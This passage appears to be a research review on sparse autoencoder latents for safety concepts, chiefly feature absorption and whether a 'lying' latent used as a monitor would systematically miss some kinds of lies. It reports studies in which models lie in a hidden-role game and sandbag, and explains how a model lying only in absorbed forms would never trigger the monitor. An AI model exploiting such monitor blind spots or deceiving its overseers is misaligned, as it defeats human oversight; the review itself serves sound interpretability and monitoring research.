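Searches in open models also return many latents for one safety concept. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied whether step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to adopt a user's mistaken answer. In a supplementary analysis, they searched Neuronpedia's labels for "sycophantic" and took the 50 best-matching latents from one layer of each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

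Their published tables contain 33 entries for Llama, 32 for Qwen (three of them repeats) and 20 for Gemma. Some labels are close to the target, including "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery" in Qwen and "receiving compliments" in Llama. Others have no obvious connection to it, such as "presidential", "tragic" and the word fragment "icial" in Llama, or "fierce" in Qwen. Four of the Llama latents are labelled "respect". None of the Gemma labels refers to flattery, though two concern fans of sports or other things.

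Feng and colleagues then tracked these latents while the models reasoned. Where reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the latents' activity dropped sharply in the first half of the reasoning. Where the model ended up agreeing with the user anyway, the activity persisted or grew. This suggests that the groups contain some signal related to sycophancy, but not that each latent tracks it. They scaled each latent separately, so the results don't show whether "people pleasing" was more active than "fans". They describe the analysis as illustrative rather than independent evidence.

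The Gemma dictionary is probably much smaller than the Llama one, since its index numbers stay below 16,000 while Llama's run to almost 128,000. But the models, layers and styles of label also differ, and any of these differences, including dictionary size, could explain why one list includes "people pleasing" and another doesn't.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, selected latents by behaviour instead. They generated sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses, ran them through Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds using the activity of the SAE latents. Most of the probe's weights were close to zero but a few were very large, which suggests that a small number of latents carry much of the usable signal. This method doesn't depend on labels, but a large weight shows only that a latent helps separate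 these particular responses. They also used one standard set of dictionaries per model, so they couldn't see whether the outliers would persist at other dictionary sizes.

For refusal, the estimated number of latents depends heavily on the method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often each latent fires on harmful requests that the model refused and on harmless ones that it answered. For each of 11 test sets, it lists the 1,000 latents with the largest difference. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents, about 5% of the dictionary, appear in all 11 lists. The others appear in only some lists and correspond to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. The number of shared latents partly reflects the cutoff of 1,000, which the paper uses only as a diagnostic. A latent that responds to harmful subject matter would also rank highly, even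 if it had nothing to do with refusing.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* starts from a single direction that separates refusals from other responses and finds a much shorter list of latents, including ones for hedging, officialese, polite phrasing, apology and the first person. Only one latent produces the standard opening word of a refusal, and the causal effect comes through that word. The others seem to represent the style of a refusal. A search for "refusal" could reasonably return all of them, but ablating most of them might do little to stop the model from refusing.

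### The missing comparison across sizes

No published study appears to have tracked one safety concept, such as lying or sycophancy, across dictionaries of several sizes trained on the same layer. Such a study could use the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Tian and colleagues tested, which all come from a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found that average recall fell as dictionary size grew, even after controlling for how often each latent fires. Their averages cover latents of every kind, so recall for a particular safety concept could be better or worse.

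*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, covers dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstructions and higher scores for automatic labels, but for most types of SAE they were worse at detecting chosen concepts and separating them from each other. On a separation test that ablates a set number of latents, most types still did worse at larger sizes when the researchers varied that number. This suggests the decline wasn't just an artefact of ablating a smaller share of the larger dictionaries. Individual latents can therefore become easier to interpret as a dictionary grows, even as the dictionary becomes less useful for detecting a concept chosen in advance.

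The closest comparison involving a safety concept is in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026). Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the paper breaks them into simpler parts, including one for refusal. With more latents, an SAE produced more and finer parts. Singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, produced only slightly more parts and no finer ones. The level of detail depended on the method as well as the vectors. But this comparison concerns steering vectors in general and doesn't show how refusal itself divides at each size.

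A direct study would start with a large set of statements labeled as lies or honest. At each dictionary size, it would measure the recall of the best single latent and the number of latents a probe needs to reach a given F1. If recall fell and the number of latents rose as the dictionary grew, that would be good evidence that the concept fragments.

### Three explanations for a long list of latents

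When a search for "deception" returns many latents, someone building a monitor needs to know whether they are parts of one concept, separate concepts that share an English word, or the product of unreliable labels.

Biological weapons are the clearest candidate for a true split in the Sonnet lists. The 1M list has one latent for the subject, and the 34M list has at least seven, covering topics such as terrorist use, accidental release and modifying viruses. Huben's tally records this as a single match. If the narrower latents together fire on roughly the same passages as the general one, a monitor could combine them and lose little.

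Combining latents would be a mistake if they represented different concepts. Sarcastic praise is an insult, and saying "me too" is usually just friendly, so a sycophancy monitor that included latents for both would raise many false alarms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses SAE stitching to distinguish finer versions of existing latents from entirely new ones, based on how transferred latents affect reconstruction. This test offers some help, but it doesn't settle which latents belong in a monitor, because a new latent might still represent a kind of lie that was too rare for the smaller dictionary to learn.

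Labels can also suggest differences that don't exist, or hide ones that do. The 34M list has two latents whose labels both describe modifying viruses to make them more transmissible or more harmful. They may be duplicates, or they may respond to different contexts that the labels omit. The latent for "treacherous turns" in the main text is labeled "people exposing their true goals after a triggering event" in the appendix, so someone who saw only the labels might count it twice. Testing latents on newly written passages would expose some of these errors. For example, the "presidential" latent would probably not fire on new examples of sycophancy.

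The nine 34M latents under the deception heading may not all be pieces of one concept. Two of them, "references to entities that are deceived" and "people fooling, tricking, or deceiving others", could well be. Getting close to someone for an ulterior motive is arguably a separate concept. Another latent, labeled as text that expresses an opinion or takes a stance, has no clear connection with deception.

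## Feature absorption: why a general latent misses some of its own cases

Feature absorption occurs when a general latent does not fire on some cases of its concept because a more specific latent fires there and also supplies the general concept's direction. Chanin and colleagues coined the term while studying first-letter latents. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for words that start with S fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. The decoder direction of the "short" latent includes some of the "starts with S" direction, so the reconstruction still encodes the word's first letter.

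An ordinary split, such as the one between upper-case and lower-case L, leaves latents with accurate labels. After absorption, a general label such as "starts with S" is no longer accurate, because the latent doesn't fire on "short" and some other words. Reading the examples that activate the latent most strongly won't reveal these exceptions.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) expresses the difference with sets. Let θ be the set of inputs on which a latent fires. In a split, θ is roughly the union of smaller sets θ₁, …, θᵣ that barely overlap, one for each of the more specific latents. In absorption,

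μ(C ∖ θ) > 0

where C is a child concept, θ is the set on which the parent's latent fires, and μ measures how often inputs occur. In words, the parent latent fails to fire on some share of the child's cases. This definition includes misses of any origin. Chanin and colleagues' version is narrower, because another latent must also supply the missing direction.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can lower the training loss, using a family of dictionaries that differ in a single number, δ. A parent concept has the direction f₁ and a child concept the direction f₂, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The child occurs only with the parent, so an activation is f₁ when the parent occurs alone (probability p₁₀), f₁ + f₂ when both occur (probability p₁₁), and zero when neither does.

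The dictionary has two latents and no biases:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent matches its concept exactly. As δ rises towards 1, the parent latent fires less strongly whenever the child concept is present, and the child latent's decoder direction includes more of the parent concept's direction to compensate.

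When the parent occurs alone, the parent latent fires at (f₁ − δf₂) · f₁ = 1 and the child latent at f₂ · f₁ = 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. When both occur, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the error gives training no reason to prefer one member of the family to another. The sparsity penalty does. Before multiplying by λ, it averages

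p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises. Suppose the parent occurs on 10% of tokens and the child on 2%, so that p₁₁ = 0.02 and p₁₀ = 0.08.

| δ | Parent latent when both occur | Penalty | Penalty counting decoder lengths | Parent latent's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.112 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.108 | 80% |

At δ = 1, the parent latent fires on 8% of tokens although its concept occurs on 10%, so its recall is 80%, while its precision is still 100%. Recall drops only when δ reaches 1 because a ReLU passes on any positive reading, however weak. Gemma Scope's SAEs use a variant, JumpReLU, that sets readings below a threshold to zero, so a latent there could start missing cases before δ reaches 1.

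A parent latent can also stop firing on the cases of more than one child feature. If ten non-overlapping child features each made up 5% of the parent's cases and each had its own latent, full absorption would cut the parent latent's recall to 50%.

The proof's penalty counts only firing strengths. That is a gap, because the child's decoder direction grows longer as it absorbs the parent's, and SAEs like those for Claude 3 Sonnet pay for that length. The length is √(1 + δ²), so the penalty becomes

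p₁₀ + p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

At δ = 1 this is 0.08 + 0.02 × √2, or about 0.108. The reduction shrinks from 0.020 to about 0.012, but each step toward absorption still lowers the total. This happens for the same reason as splitting, which is that the straight line to f₁ + f₂ has length √2, while the route along f₁ and then f₂ has length 2. Other SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1 instead of penalizing the length. Dorrell shows that the two approaches have the same optimal dictionaries, apart from scaling, so the conclusion applies to both.

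Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only one family of dictionaries, with perpendicular directions, equal strengths and no biases. It shows that the loss falls steadily as a dictionary moves from separate latents to absorbed ones. It doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs, and it can't show that training will follow that path.

### Toy models with known features

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature occurred in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each.

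They then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, but kept its overall frequency at 5%. The result closely matched the δ = 1 dictionary. The parent latent had the correct decoder direction but didn't fire when the child was present, and the child latent's decoder direction was a mixture of the two features. Since the child was present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences, the parent latent had a recall of 80%. The two unrelated features kept perfect latents, so the hierarchy caused the damage, not a general failure of training.

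Features in a language model probably vary in strength and don't always form strict hierarchies. Two variations on the toy model allow for this. In both, the parent latent often fires weakly instead of not firing at all, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption.

| Variation | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
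| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first variation, the child latent adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, which can't match every strength of the parent feature. Judging from the numbers, it supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction. When the parent feature's strength is 1.00, the parent latent adds the missing 0.22. When the strength is 0.75, the child latent supplies slightly too much, and the parent latent doesn't activate.

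In the second variation, 95% of the child's occurrences came with the parent and 5% came without it. Absorption now causes reconstruction error, because the child latent adds some of the parent's direction even when the parent is absent. This error grows with the square of δ, while the reduction in the sparsity penalty grows in proportion to δ, so a small amount of absorption still lowers the total loss. The parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both features were present.

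How much partial absorption matters depends on how someone uses the latent. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the parent latent exceeds 0.5 would catch the cases at 0.67 but miss those at 0.22, while one that responds to any firing would catch both.

Absorption also doesn't depend on the penalty used in the proof. Some SAEs don't penalize firing strength and instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest-firing latents. In a BatchTopK SAE, this limit applies across a batch of activations, with an average of k latents per activation. Chanin and colleagues trained one on 12 features, including one parent and one child, and found absorption there too. Because the limit is fixed, an SAE that uses one latent for parent and child together can use another to reduce error elsewhere.

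### "Starts with S" in Gemma 2 2B

Researchers can easily label the data for the first-letter task, but a language model has to learn which letter each token starts with, because it receives tokens as index numbers, not as strings of letters.

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then searched each Gemma Scope dictionary for the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly closer than the others.

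None of the dictionaries' letter latents matched the probes. The letter latents had high precision and poor recall when L0, the average number of active latents, was low, and the reverse when it was high. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

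Poor recall could have many causes, so Chanin and colleagues examined one failure closely. In a dictionary for layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe correctly classifies "short" from the same activation and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

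The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.) But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on its own words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Two ablations tested whether the model uses that contribution. The researchers measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Setting latent 1085 to zero on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. But a latent for a whole word might affect spelling in another way, for instance if later layers use it to identify the word. So the researchers repeated the ablation after removing the probe's direction from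 latent 1085's decoder direction, and the effect disappeared.

The model therefore had and used the information that "short" starts with S. In this dictionary, that information came from a latent whose obvious label, "the word short", doesn't mention letters. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment establishes this for only one latent in one dictionary.

An editing experiment also supports this explanation, though less directly. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model output by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and turning up the latent for a different letter. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, the average effect was substantial, but the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a latent to zero does nothing on a word where it was already inactive. Chanin and colleagues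 didn't check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

### The absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into a measurement. For each letter and dictionary, they:

1. found the main latents for the letter with their k-sparse probing test for splits, so that an ordinary split wouldn't count as absorption;
2. collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired, using a random 200 if there were more;
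3. estimated the effect of ablating each latent on those words;
4. counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeded that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 500 words starting with S, the main latents miss 100 of them, and 60 of those meet the conditions in the last step. The main latents miss 20% of the words, but the absorption rate is 60 out of 500, or 12%. The other 40 misses may be ordinary errors, or absorption that the test is too strict to count.

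Chanin and colleagues deliberately made the test strict. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive, so it misses partial absorption, and it also misses cases where two or more latents share the parent's direction. They think the measured rates are probably underestimates. They set the thresholds by inspecting examples and judged that other values would work about as well, such as anything from 0.5 to 3.0 for the gap between ablation effects. Shi and colleagues add that the test lacks an estimate of false positives and compares latents with supervised probes instead of the model's own units.

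The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26 layers. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it produces its answer, so ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not it has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues still expect that absorption continues in later layers.

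Within those limits, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, with average rates of up to about 35%. The rates varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern by layer. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, so it isn't limited to Gemma Scope.

Absorption rates were higher in the wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Both trends fit the proof. A wider dictionary probably has latents for more individual words, and each of them can absorb the letter. A stronger push towards sparsity increases the benefit of absorption.

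These trends don't point to a safe setting. Allowing more latents to fire reduces absorption but also makes the letter latents less precise. Shrinking the dictionary worsens another error, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent. Hedging therefore arises from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

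### SAEBench's version of the test

*SAEBench* replaced the ablations with a calculation that works at every layer. It first measures how much of the probe's direction an activation contains, then how much of it each latent supplies. If the main latents supply less than the activation contains, the score for that word is

A / (A + M)

where M is the amount from the main latents and A is the amount from other latents that add to it. For example, if an activation contains 10 units of "starts with S", and the main latents supply 4 and other latents 6, the score is 0.6. The dictionary's score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly, including zeros for those with no absorption.

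This version includes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The original test ignores both and so probably undercounts absorption, since manual inspection had shown that most absorption in some SAEs took one or both of these forms. But the published settings for this version require no minimum contribution from an absorbing latent and no minimum similarity to the probe, and they don't limit how many latents can count. A latent that adds a small amount of the letter's direction by chance therefore raises the score, so this version probably overcounts absorption.

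They nevertheless show the same trends. Between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption increased with dictionary size for every type of SAE that *SAEBench* trained, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several levels of detail at once. The Gemma Scope dictionaries showed the same pattern from 16,000 latents to a million, in both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. Higher L0 again meant less absorption. Absorption was highest in standard ReLU SAEs, the type the proof describes.

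*SAEBench* trained all its dictionaries on the same 500 million tokens. Larger dictionaries therefore had fewer examples per latent, so some of their extra absorption could reflect less complete training rather than their size. The original experiment and the proof make this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The absorption score's reliability is uncertain. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the benchmark's metrics but left out absorption because it diagnoses a specific fault instead of measuring general quality. Two of the six failed badly, including spurious correlation removal, the separation test on which larger dictionaries had generally done worse. At some settings, its score fell as an SAE received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, so the test is poor evidence about dictionary size. The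 audit doesn't show that the absorption score has similar problems, but small differences in that score between dictionaries deserve caution until someone measures how much it varies by chance.

### Why a hierarchy is unstable

Under Dorrell's rule, no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when one particular other latent does. This leads to the same conclusion as the δ proof without assuming that proof's family of dictionaries. The rule applies even to local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. So if a dictionary has both a complete "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent, some small change will lower the loss unless their decoder directions are identical. In the δ family, for example, the dog latent fires slightly less on labradors, and the labrador latent's direction takes in slightly more of "dog".

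Independent concepts are stable because each also occurs without the other. If a "night" latent absorbed part of the "rain" direction, it would slightly reduce the sparsity penalty on rainy nights but add error on dry ones. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", can also be stable because their latents never fire together, so there is never a sparsity penalty for both at once.

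A dictionary can therefore become stable by turning a hierarchy into exclusive categories. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, while absorption keeps "dog" but restricts it to dogs that no other latent covers. In Dorrell's account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

This helps explain why the exceptions look arbitrary. Which words the "starts with S" latent misses depends on which words have their own latents, and that depends partly on word frequency and dictionary size. The missed words need not have anything else in common. A general latent should therefore have different exceptions in dictionaries of different sizes, even if its label stays the same.

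Partial absorption fits the theory too. In the toy model where the parent feature's strength varied, the parent latent usually fired weakly alongside the child latent but went silent when the parent feature was weak enough. The child latent therefore sometimes fired without the parent latent, which is all Dorrell's rule requires.

The theory assumes an idealized encoder, and the conditions it gives are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. Dorrell's check on GPT-2 small also didn't identify which latents had become exclusive by absorbing a parent.

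Some authors use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which the children disappear and only the parent's latent remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this would be the cheaper arrangement. In their model, k children of the same parent are active at once. Each has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is distinctive to the child and α is its strength. The penalty is λ for each active latent, however strongly it fires. Using k child latents costs λk and leaves no error, while using one parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent latent is therefore at least as cheap when

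λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With one active child, there is no threshold, because both arrangements use a single latent and only the one with the child latent is exact. A token such as "short" is one word, so this mechanism can't explain why the "starts with S" latent misses it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their result from the missed cases that Chanin and colleagues measured. An "absorption" figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the parent latent or the child latents fail.

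### A synthetic study that found no merging

The strongest reason for caution about the theory comes from *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026). In a research agenda, Lionel Levine proves that the best dictionary for two nested features contains one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. Plascencia followed a protocol from that agenda to test whether trained SAEs learn the same kind of dictionary when there are many features.

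The artificial data had 256 features, arranged in 128 pairs, in a 64-dimensional space. In a nested pair, the second feature could occur only when the first did. Plascencia varied the share of nested pairs, the penalty weight and the dictionary size, and trained 20 SAEs for each of ten combinations of these settings. A latent counted as a merge if its direction was very close to a combination of two features and clearly different from either one.

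None of the 200 SAEs contained a merge, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, but none recovered the true features either. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly using latents that mostly didn't correspond to features. The typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for a match. In dictionaries with 256 latents, 12 to 28 times as many latents were active as there were features present. Doubling the training time for one combination barely changed the results. Plascencia trained another 3,300 SAEs with a more usual training method, covering all 165 combinations in the protocol, and again found no merges and no full recoveries.

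These results don't show that hierarchies are harmless. A parent latent can lose some of its cases only if there is a parent latent to begin with, and here there usually wasn't. The conditions also gave absorption little chance to appear:

- The child occurred in only one of every 32 of the parent's occurrences, against one in five in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues. It occurred in about one activation in a thousand, so the saving from absorbing it was about fifty times smaller.
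- The definition of a merge excludes mild absorption. If the directions are perpendicular, δ has to reach about 0.48 before a latent counts. The toy model in which the child sometimes occurred alone had a δ of about 0.33.
- About eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions, which makes them much harder to separate than four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions.

The study shows that training may not produce the dictionary that theory identifies as best. Plascencia leaves open whether the difference comes from the encoder, the number of features, the limited data or the course of training. The δ proof has the same weakness because it also analyses two features in isolation. The main evidence for absorption in language models is therefore the first-letter experiments, where latents track recognizable concepts and ablation confirms at least one missed case in detail.

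Those experiments cover only spelling, where the hierarchy is unusually strict. The word "short" always starts with S, but a more abstract concept may occur with the broader concept it seems to belong to only most of the time. The toy model with 95% co-occurrence suggests that absorption would then be weaker, and the general latent would fire faintly on some of its cases instead of not firing at all.

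## Whether a latent labelled "lying" would miss some lies

If a latent for words that start with S can miss "short", a latent labelled "lying" might miss false excuses. Nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. The reason to expect it is an analogy with spelling, which depends on four premises:

1. The model has a general feature for lying.
2. Particular kinds of lie, such as false excuses or denials of a mistake, always or nearly always bring that feature with them.
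3. Some of these kinds are common enough in the SAE's training text to get latents of their own.
4. The overseer monitors only the general latent.

If all four premises hold, absorption would lower the training loss. A "false excuse" latent would supply the lying direction and the "lying" latent would not activate, so an overseer watching that latent would miss the lie. The premises are easy to check for first letters but hard to check for lies.

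### Whether there is a general feature to absorb

Absorption requires a parent concept, in this case a general concept of lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, say that detection would be easiest if some feature were active whenever the model deceived. But they expect simpler, more reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. Even sophisticated behaviour may lack a shared cause. For example, a chess program can often play discovered attacks without any component that represents them, because each move comes from the same general search.

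Experiments with linear probes suggest that models have both general and specific directions for deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one (0.5 is chance), was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading datasets. It was 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

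They then restricted the probe to between 7 and 15 directions, still training it only on role-play. Its scores rose from 0.71 to 0.93 and from 0.61 to 0.83. Choosing those directions required labelled examples from the test datasets, so this isn't a usable detector, but it shows that these kinds of deception have something in common.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar mixture of general and specific directions. Probes trained on one kind of truth or lie often transferred poorly to another, while a probe trained on all of them did well. The specific directions also steered the model better than the general ones. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the direction found by a deception probe and looked for another. They found about 20 in one model and nearly 100 in others, though some of these may reflect different cues in the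 same data.

The most impressive transfer result comes from *Rift* (2026), in which a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the probe may have learned to recognize the template rather than the lying.

The first premise is therefore plausible in a weak form, in which a general direction exists alongside many narrower ones. A "lying" latent will also miss any lies that don't involve the general direction, but not because of absorption.

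### Whether each kind of lie implies the general one

Absorption depends on the model's features, so it would occur here only if the model represented lying whenever it represented a false excuse. A false excuse is a lie by definition, just as "short" starts with S, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the model represents both together. A person can conceal a mistake without lying, by saying nothing.

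This premise may not hold for some lies. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models produced themselves, includes cases where a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested a previously published direction on these denials in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and got an AUROC of 0.148, which means the direction usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

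*The Geometry of Lies* found that a direction of this type responds more to how a reply is worded than to whether the model knows the answer. So the result means we can't assume that a general lying feature was present, the way we can assume that "short" starts with S, though it doesn't prove that the feature was absent. If the feature accompanies a kind of lie most but not all of the time, absorption would probably be partial.

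### Which kinds of lie would get their own latents

If lies followed the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, a dictionary with a million live latents would have an even chance of learning a latent for a kind of lie that occurred about once per million tokens. Political falsehoods in news reports might occur well above that frequency, but a coding assistant's false claim that it ran the tests might be too rare, because SAEs are often trained on web text instead of conversations with models.

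Absorption should therefore make a general "lying" latent miss the common kinds of lie, which have their own latents, but still fire on the rare ones. If the latent catches familiar lies but misses a strange new one, absorption is probably not the reason.

Adding conversations to the dictionary's training text would change which lies the latent misses. The dictionary might gain a latent for false claims about running tests, which would help someone who looked for it. But the new latent could also absorb the general one on those claims, so that the general latent no longer fires on them.

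### Why the gap would be silent

The fourth premise matters because an overseer who reads only the "lying" latent can't distinguish an absorbed lie from an honest answer. The latent is zero in both cases. The label doesn't show that some lies are missed, because researchers choose labels by reading examples on which the latent fired. Reviewing the monitor's alarms won't reveal the problem either, because the missed lies didn't trigger an alarm.

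A high score for the label is also weak evidence that the latent will fire on new lies. In a dictionary of a million latents, Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between how well a latent's label scored and how reliably the latent fired on new passages like its own examples. Templeton and colleagues say they have shown only that many of their safety latents are plausibly useful, not that any actually is.

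Absorption would also make the misses systematic, which is particularly dangerous. Suppose a latent fires on 60% of lies. If it misses lies at random, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But if it misses every false excuse and catches every other lie, a model that lies only by making false excuses will never trigger it.

### Deception latents during actual lies

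*The Secret Agenda* provides the most direct test of labelled latents. The model plays a game as the hidden leader of a faction, and the other players ask it outright which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once. For Gemma 2, the researchers searched the labels of a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty", then checked which latents fired during the lies.

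Four latents were inactive in most of the examples: those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only one latent, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The paper doesn't give firing rates, and it used few trials per model.

Absorption could produce this pattern if the secrecy latent supplied the lying direction. The researchers didn't test this by comparing the latent's decoder direction with a lie probe or by ablating the latent. A simpler explanation for the latent's activity is that the game's instructions discuss secret loyalties and hidden roles.

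Misleading labels seem the most likely explanation for the four latents that did not fire. Two have labels about politicians and news, so they might not fire on a player's claim about a game. The other two probably got their labels from passages that describe deception. When a player falsely writes "I am a Liberal", the sentence doesn't describe deception, and an honest player could write the same thing.

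A search confined to one layer might also miss a useful latent. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared latents under truthful and deceptive instructions. At layer 16, one of the two most responsive latents was active almost only under truthful instructions, while at layer 32 the pattern reversed.

That study is also the best evidence that some latents track deception, because a few of them separated the two conditions almost perfectly. But the study selected these latents for that separation, so they may respond to the instruction to deceive rather than to the lie.

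Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how serious this problem can be. They selected "reasoning" latents by a similar contrast, then inserted a few words associated with each latent into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents fired on the altered text. A similar test for deception would insert words such as "pretend" and "secret" into honest text.

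*The Secret Agenda* also steered more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B, chosen for labels related to deception, identity and concealment. Turning down any single deception latent didn't stop the model from lying, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Turning down three latents together occasionally prevented a lie but made the output much less coherent. Turning up a latent for people falling for trickery could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have.

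Absorption would produce the main failure, since suppressing a latent has no effect where it is already inactive. But the same failure would occur if the latents had no role in lying, so the steering results can't distinguish absorption from a wrong label.

### A study that found 112 "deception" features

Lim, Leow and Chia had more success with steering in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026). A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict a model component's output from that component's input. This lets researchers trace how latents in one layer influence those in later layers.

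Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 100 prompts containing a random string, such as "xhf2l1jk", and an instruction to keep it hidden, then asked for the string. Starting from words such as "private" and "confidential", they traced influences through the model and kept the 112 latents that could flip the outcome when steered. The ten most common each appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts.

Turning down these ten made the model reveal the string in every case where it had been withholding it. Turning them up was less reliable. It made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, but also reveal it in half the cases where it had been withholding it.

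Turning down two latents together, labelled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", made the model reveal the string every time, compared with an average of 45.8% of the time for control pairs. The control pairs came from the same list of 112 selected latents, so this result doesn't show how the pair compares with ordinary latents.

The paper's definition of deception covers only withholding information on a user's instructions, and keeping a password secret on request is not lying. The study shows that a behaviour can involve many latents and that a few of them can control it, but not that a general lying latent exists or that other latents absorbed it. The latents' labels describe the task well, but "deception" is too broad a name for the group.

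### Reading many latents instead of one

An overseer can avoid relying on the fourth premise by training a probe on many latents. Absorption moves the general direction into other latents in the dictionary, so a probe that reads those latents could recover it. If such a probe still fails, absorption is unlikely to be the main cause.

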